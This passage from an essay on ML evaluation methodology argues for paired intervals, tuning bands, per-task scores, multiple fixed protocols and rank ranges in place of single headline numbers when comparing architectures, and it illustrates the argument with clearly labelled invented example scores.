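A study of the overall rate would have to start from published claims instead of suspected problems. The researchers could:

- list every claim that one architecture beats another in a chosen set of conferences and years, and draw a random sample with one pair per paper;
- fix the stricter protocol before seeing any results, and apply each change separately so that they can tell which one caused a flip;
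- count a flip only if the lead exceeds the noise both before and after, and report ties as a separate result;
- publish the outcome for every claim in the sample, including those they couldn't test.

*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) counts a reversal when the lead on one task and the average lead over all tasks have opposite signs. Comparing the leads under the loose and strict protocols in the same way would give a flip rate.

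If the true rate were about 15 percent, a sample of 200 claims would estimate it to within about 5 percentage points. Claims that nobody can reproduce are a harder problem. *RECLAIM* (2026) cites an effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the original code. AI agents may eventually make such work much easier, but in *RECLAIM*'s test, the best agent reproduced only 15 percent of the papers in the reimplementation tier.

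Suppose 24 of those 162 papers, or 15 percent, had contained a flip. The rate for all 255 could then be anywhere from 9 percent, if none of the missing papers contained one, to 46 percent, if they all did. The missing papers would therefore add far more uncertainty than the limited sample size.

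## What to report instead of one number per architecture

Nobody knows how often rankings flip in general, so a reader who sees one score per architecture can't tell whether a particular lead would hold up. The score doesn't show how much results vary between runs, how thoroughly the researchers tuned the architecture, which tasks it does well on, or whether another reasonable protocol would give the same order.

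Other researchers may also use the number in ways its publishers did not intend. The Well is a collection of physics simulations on which networks learn to predict the next state of a system, such as a turbulent fluid. Its creators published scores for four networks as rough examples, with little or no tuning and at most 12 hours of training each. Other researchers later treated them as serious baselines. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) tried a few dozen settings per task for one of the four, the TFNO, which represents a physical field as a sum of waves. Under the same time limit, the tuned TFNO had lower error than the published results for both the TFNO and the closely related FNO on 15 of 17 tasks, including one where its error was at least 75 times lower.

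Pincha and colleagues tuned the TFNO, and on five tasks it then beat a convolutional network that had led the published table. They didn't tune the other networks, so the result doesn't show that the TFNO is the better architecture. But it shows that a new network could have beaten the published numbers without having a better design.

If the test has no leaks and nobody picked the result by its test score, a single number still shows that the architecture can reach about that level with at least one recipe. It is much weaker evidence of the architecture's limits. Single numbers are also enough to rank architectures whose scores are very far apart, such as AlexNet and ConvNeXt.

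It also supports the narrow claim that an architecture ranks first on this benchmark, though that can mean first on the benchmark's own questions or first on the wider population of similar questions. *New Report*, a 2026 summary from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes between these two kinds of accuracy. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population, because an estimate for the population must also allow for luck in which questions the benchmark includes.

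### Paired differences with intervals

Suppose researchers test architectures A, B and C on the same five random splits of a dataset, under two protocols they fixed in advance. Protocol 1 counts every test item equally, and protocol 2 counts every class equally, however many items it has. Either could be right, depending on the use. The researchers tune and train separately for each protocol and get these invented scores.

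| Split | Protocol 1: A | B | C | A − B | Protocol 2: A | B | C | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2 | 80.4 | 77.1 | 0.8 | 78.0 | 78.9 | 74.8 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 76.0 | −0.4 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 73.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 82.0 | 81.1 | 77.8 | 0.9 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 75.5 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 80.3 | 79.6 | 76.9 | 0.7 | 77.4 | 78.2 | 74.1 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 76.2 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 73.9 | 0.1 |
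| Mean | **80.7** | 80.3 | 76.8 | 0.4 | 77.8 | **78.2** | 74.3 | −0.4 |

A table of headline numbers would put A first under protocol 1 and B first under protocol 2. To see whether either lead is reliable, the researchers take the difference on each split and calculate a 95 percent interval for its mean:

mean difference ± 2.78 × *s*/√5

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the five differences, and 2.78 is the multiplier for five runs.

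| Comparison | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.4 (−0.3 to 1.1) | −0.4 (−1.0 to 0.2) |
| A − C | 3.9 (3.4 to 4.4) | 3.5 (3.1 to 3.9) |
| B − C | 3.5 (2.7 to 4.3) | 3.9 (3.7 to 4.1) |

The interval for A − B includes zero under both protocols, and the sign of the difference changes from one protocol to the other. Both architectures beat C on every split under both protocols. These results support reporting that A and B both rank above C and that the order of A and B is unresolved.

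Under protocol 1, pairing the scores by split halves the standard error of A − B, from 0.50 to 0.25.

If the true gap between A and B under protocol 1 is 0.4 points, the researchers would need about 16 splits for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. But more runs might show that A is better when items are weighted equally and B is better when classes are weighted equally, in which case the report should give both results.

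Even a few comparisons need a correction for multiple tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) considers four equally good models, which make six pairs. It puts the risk of a false winner at about 26 percent if the tests are independent and about 19 percent in a simulation. The example with A, B and C also has six comparisons. After a Bonferroni correction for all six, the lower limits of the leads over C are still at least 2.2 points.

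#### When researchers can't repeat the training

For finished models, researchers can pair the results by test item instead. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a program that takes a table of right and wrong answers and reports the lead, its interval and the number of items. In a comparison of nine language models on a broad knowledge test, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant after correction for testing all 36 pairs.

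*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) proposes reporting the number of test items divided by the number needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of the observed size. A ratio below 1 means the gap is unresolved. On one public leaderboard, the gap was unresolved for 11 of 40 model pairs. On another, with 12,032 questions, it was unresolved for 4 of the 9 neighboring pairs in the top ten, or 6 of 9 after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject.

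This standard is stricter than the usual significance test because a lead must reach 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. One of Kotawala's pairs differs by 0.46 points with a p-value of 0.049, yet its ratio is only about one half. Kotawala stresses that an unresolved pair isn't necessarily equal.

Asking each model the same questions several times and averaging the scores can also make smaller leads detectable. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a lead on HumanEval must be about 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. None of these intervals, which are based on test questions, accounts for random variation between training runs.

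Researchers who do repeat training need to count the repeats correctly. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares optimizers by training each with the same five seeds, and it doesn't count measurements taken during one run as separate repeats. But it computes its intervals by repeatedly resampling the five paired differences. With so few runs, this typically gives intervals only about two-thirds as wide as the formula above does, which makes leads look more certain than they are.

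### Scores across tuning budgets

A plot of the expected best score against the tuning budget can mislead because researchers estimate the curve from a limited number of trials. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew different samples of 25 trials from an experiment that compared an LSTM with a simpler network on sorting documents by topic. The LSTM eventually overtook the simpler network in some samples but never did in others.

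Lourie and colleagues therefore add a band that contains the entire true curve with a chosen probability. They use the observed trials to bound *F*(*v*), the probability that one random setting scores *v* or less. Raising these bounds to the power *n* gives bounds on the probability that the best of *n* trials scores *v* or less. For example, if between 60 and 80 percent of settings score 80 or less, the best of five trials scores 80 or less with a probability between 0.6⁵ and 0.8⁵, or 8 to 33 percent.

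They tentatively suggest three grades of evidence, which apply when the pattern holds over a substantial part of the curve:

- weak, if one architecture's band excludes the other's estimated curve;
- fair, if each band excludes the other's estimated curve;
- strong, if the bands don't overlap.

A comparison with 48 trials per network and 80 percent bands gave strong evidence that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor at every budget on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

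Such a curve would have helped readers of The Well's table. Seven of the 17 TFNO runs that Pincha and colleagues selected were still improving when the 12 hours ended. On one task, allowing 36 hours reduced the error by a further factor of 4.7.

### Scores for each task

Researchers must compute a score for each task before averaging, so reporting every score takes almost no extra work. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 language models on 57 school and university subjects. The models fell into clearly separate groups in high school macroeconomics, but no two differed detectably in abstract algebra, so ranking them by overall average would be misleading for that subject.

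When a paper gives a score for every task, readers can apply the tests Oh used to find fragile leads. A lead fails if its effect size, the average lead divided by its standard deviation across tasks, is 0.2 or less. The limit is 60 percent for the win rate and 20 percent for the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would reverse the lead.

In the earlier example, A has an error of 0.50 on all five datasets, while B has 0.49 on four and 0.80 on the fifth. A has the lower mean error, and its effect size of 0.38 passes. But A wins on only 20 percent of the datasets, and removing the fifth puts B ahead, so A fails the other two tests. An accurate summary is that A has the lower average error because B does badly on one dataset.

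The table covers five of Oh's ten leaderboard analyses and gives the share of leads in each that failed at least one test. Each analysis covered up to 20 top models.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Leads that failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (knowledge questions) | 57 | 39% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 44% |
| TabArena, multiclass datasets | 8 | 59% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting), absolute error | 72 | 62% |
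| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 75% |

The two forecasting rows cover the same models and datasets, but squared error gives more weight to large mistakes, so a single unusual dataset can more easily decide the average. On HELM MMLU, the failure rate was highest among the top ten models, where claims to be the best are most common. The rate hardly changed when Oh used only 7 of the 57 subjects, which suggests that adding similar tasks doesn't make a lead more consistent.

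A lead can pass all three tests without reflecting a real difference, because none of them accounts for the number of tasks. On the TabArena datasets in the table, 41 percent of leads passed all three, but the Wilcoxon test, a standard significance test, found a difference in only 7 percent of pairs. The three tests are a quick way to find leads that depend on a few tasks, but researchers need intervals as well.

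Oh's main concern is the wording of claims. Authors often claim "state of the art" when they have shown only the best average score. Oh recommends a narrower phrase such as "achieves lowest average error", along with the win rate and effect size. According to Oh, researchers have known about the problem for years, but authors who hedge their claims have to compete with those who don't, so conferences need to change their guidelines. Medical journals did something similar when they adopted a shared checklist for reporting clinical trials.

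### More than one defensible protocol

When neither of two protocols is stricter, researchers can report results from both. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (Monahan and da Silva, 2026) uses two protocols to compare three models that forecast daily particle pollution. One splits the data once into an earlier training part and a later test part. The other refits the models as it moves forward through time.

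Switching between these protocols changed the winner at 35.3 percent of 425 European monitoring stations and at 31.5 percent of 365 American ones. To see how much of this was ordinary instability, Monahan and da Silva also made small changes within each protocol, such as shifting the refitting dates by two weeks. These changed the winner at only 0.8 and 4.9 percent of the European stations. With nine models instead of three, switching protocols changed the winner at 60.2 percent of the European stations.

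Small adjustments, such as shifting a date, changed the winner less often than switching protocols did. If they had changed it as often, the models would be too close to rank. Here the protocol itself matters, so someone who will refit the model regularly should use the results from the second protocol.

#### A measure of disagreement

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, propose a simple measure of how often two models change order across a set of protocols. Let *N*₊ be the number of protocols in which A scores higher, *N*₋ the number in which B does, and *N* the total, including ties. The pairwise-disagreement rate is

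min(*N*₊, *N*₋) / *N*

If A leads in 30 of 48 protocols, B leads in 12 and they tie in 6, the rate is 12/48, or 25 percent. Their reversal proposition is that the rate is zero exactly when no two protocols in the set put A and B in opposite orders. This follows from the definition, since the smaller count is zero only if one model never leads. A rate of zero still allows ties, and it doesn't cover protocols outside the set.

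A high rate can also mean little when the set of protocols is small. In the example with A, B and C, the rate for A and B is 1/2, the highest possible value, but with two protocols the rate can only be 0 or 1/2. The rate also doesn't reflect the size of each lead, and both leads between A and B are within the noise.

Li and colleagues applied the measure to five alignment benchmarks for language models, so their results concern finished models rather than architectures. Two of the benchmarks test for social bias, and the other three test for truthfulness, hateful content and needless refusals. The researchers ran three models of similar size on about 295 questions per benchmark, varying the prompt wording, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples and how answers were read. This gave 48 protocols for four of the benchmarks and 12 for the fifth.

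On every benchmark, at least one pair of models changed order. On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 protocols (48 percent) reversed the more common order for one pair. On XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, all six possible orders of the three models appeared, and five still appeared when the most random answer setting was excluded.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. An evaluation program can score the answer a model writes or check which listed answer the model assigns the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, the order never changed among the 12 protocols that used only the listed answers. Among the 36 that used written answers, the highest reversal rate was still 36 percent. Some of the reversals are probably also due to chance, because there were so few questions.

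### Tied groups in place of a strict order

For a longer list of architectures, researchers can replace each rank with a range. Neuhof and Benjamini test every pair, correct for the number of tests, and count how many rivals are significantly better or worse. With *M* architectures and rank 1 as the best,

best possible rank = 1 + number significantly better

worst possible rank = *M* − number significantly worse

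In the example with A, B and C, these formulas give A and B a rank range of 1 to 2 and C a rank of 3 under both protocols.

The reliability of the ranges depends on the method used to compute them. In simulations that included architectures with equal true scores, ranges from a common resampling method contained the true ranks only 66 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Neuhof and Benjamini's method.

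They also combine the ranges from many tasks to predict an architecture's rank on a new one. On TabArena, a version of CatBoost and a version of RealMLP got the same predicted range, although CatBoost's rank was uncertain on most individual datasets and RealMLP's was precise on some and uncertain on others. The published ranges guarantee only 45 percent coverage, so they often won't contain the rank on a new dataset.

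Tied architectures don't always form separate groups. Suppose P, Q and R score 80.0, 79.2 and 78.4, and a lead must exceed 1 point to count as resolved. P and Q are tied, and so are Q and R, but P is ahead of R. Their possible ranks are 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3. Putting all three in one group would hide P's lead over R, so a report should also list the resolved pairs.

Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, has adopted a similar format. It still gives each model a unique rank by score, but beside it shows the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. According to its explanation, two models are tied if these ranges overlap. That rule is too loose, because the ranges of P and R overlap at rank 2 even though P is clearly ahead.

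### Objections

#### Repeated runs cost too much

A laboratory that can barely afford to train a large model once can't train it ten times, and better statistics only partly help. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) adjusts the comparison for each run's validation loss early in training. At the largest number of runs tested, this narrowed 8 of 9 intervals, and it could make 50 runs as informative as about 76. With fewer than 15 runs, the adjustment did more harm than good, so it doesn't help laboratories that can afford only a few. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, can predict the results of a longer hyperparameter search from 48 trials, but they note that extensive searches are impossible for the largest models.

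When large runs take too much compute to repeat, researchers can estimate the noise from repeated small runs. Ten small runs, each using a hundredth of the compute of a large one, add only 10 percent to the compute for one large run. In the noise-floor study of transformer modifications, three runs of the baseline were enough to show that many of the differences could be due to chance. An estimate from small runs is much better than none, but it is rough because the noise may be different at full size.

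Comparing architectures at several sizes also takes a manageable amount of compute. In the *ArchSpace* protocol of Wang and colleagues, the four smaller compute budgets add up to 44 percent of the largest. The platform has three levels of tuning for a new design, which take 5 runs, 20 to 30 runs, and, with a four-by-four grid, 320 to 480 runs. A team with only enough compute for the 5-run level can report that and make a weaker claim.

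#### A buyer has to choose one model

When A and B are reported as unresolved, a buyer can choose between them on price, speed or ease of use. If the buyer in the example cares about protocol 1 and picks B because it is cheaper, they will likely lose at most about 1.1 points of accuracy, the upper end of the interval. A strict ranking would have put A first without showing how little the buyer might gain by paying more for it.

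Oh accepts that average scores help people find good models, but objects to using them as proof that one model is generally better than another. For instance, a buyer who wants a chemistry tutor should look at the chemistry scores, since the model with the best average may be weak at chemistry.

#### Simple leaderboards have driven progress

The most serious objection to replacing rankings altogether is that a single number gives researchers a clear goal and makes results easy to compare. The image-classification rankings also held up well on new data. A complicated report might make the goal less clear, and few people might read it.

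A leaderboard can keep its simple order and show the uncertainty next to it, as Arena does. Researchers still have a number to improve, and readers can see which leads are too small to matter. The stable image-classification rankings also give little support for ranking near-ties.

#### More protocols give authors more room to select

If authors can choose among several protocols, they can report the one that favors their architecture. If two architectures are equally good and researchers test them under five protocols with independent results, each architecture has a 97 percent chance of leading under at least one protocol. Real protocols usually give related results, so the actual chance would be lower, but the risk remains. Li and colleagues admit that their own reporting card has this weakness, because authors could choose a convenient set of protocols.

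The remedy is to fix the protocols in advance and publish every result. A false claim is then harder to make with the same five protocols, because A would lead under all five only 3 percent of the time. A dated public plan prevents authors from dropping protocols later, but it doesn't stop them from choosing a favorable set at the start. Reviewers still have to ask whether the set covers the ways people will use the architecture.

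### A minimum report

The table gives a suggested minimum to report for architectures a team can train dozens of times and for those it can train only once or twice at full size.

| What to report | Cheap to train | Expensive to train |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Paired differences with intervals from at least ten splits, with new seeds for each | One full run each, with a paired interval over test items |
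| Noise between runs | Included in the main comparison | Three to five runs of each leading architecture at a smaller size |
| Tuning | Score at each budget, with bands | Number of trials and total compute for each architecture, with results at several sizes |
| Tasks | Every task score | Every task score |
| Protocols | At least two, fixed in advance, if more than one is defensible | One way of training, with several suitable metrics applied to the same saved predictions |
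| Order | Ranges of ranks and a list of resolved pairs | The same, treating leads within the small-scale noise as unresolved |

Ten runs give an interval about 42 percent narrower than five runs do, partly because the multiplier falls from 2.78 to 2.26. Both kinds of report should also include failed runs and rejected settings, which *ArchSpace* already asks contributors to record.

Some institutions are developing templates. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks authors to explain how they made a comparison fair, how they accounted for uncertainty, and why they left any field blank. In early 2026, NIST invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of practices for testing language models.

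For an expensive model, a team might report that A beat B by 0.9 points in one run each, with an interval over test items of 0.3 to 1.5. If smaller versions of each architecture had a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points from variation in training alone. The team could claim that its trained copy of A is better than its trained copy of B, but not that A is the better architecture.
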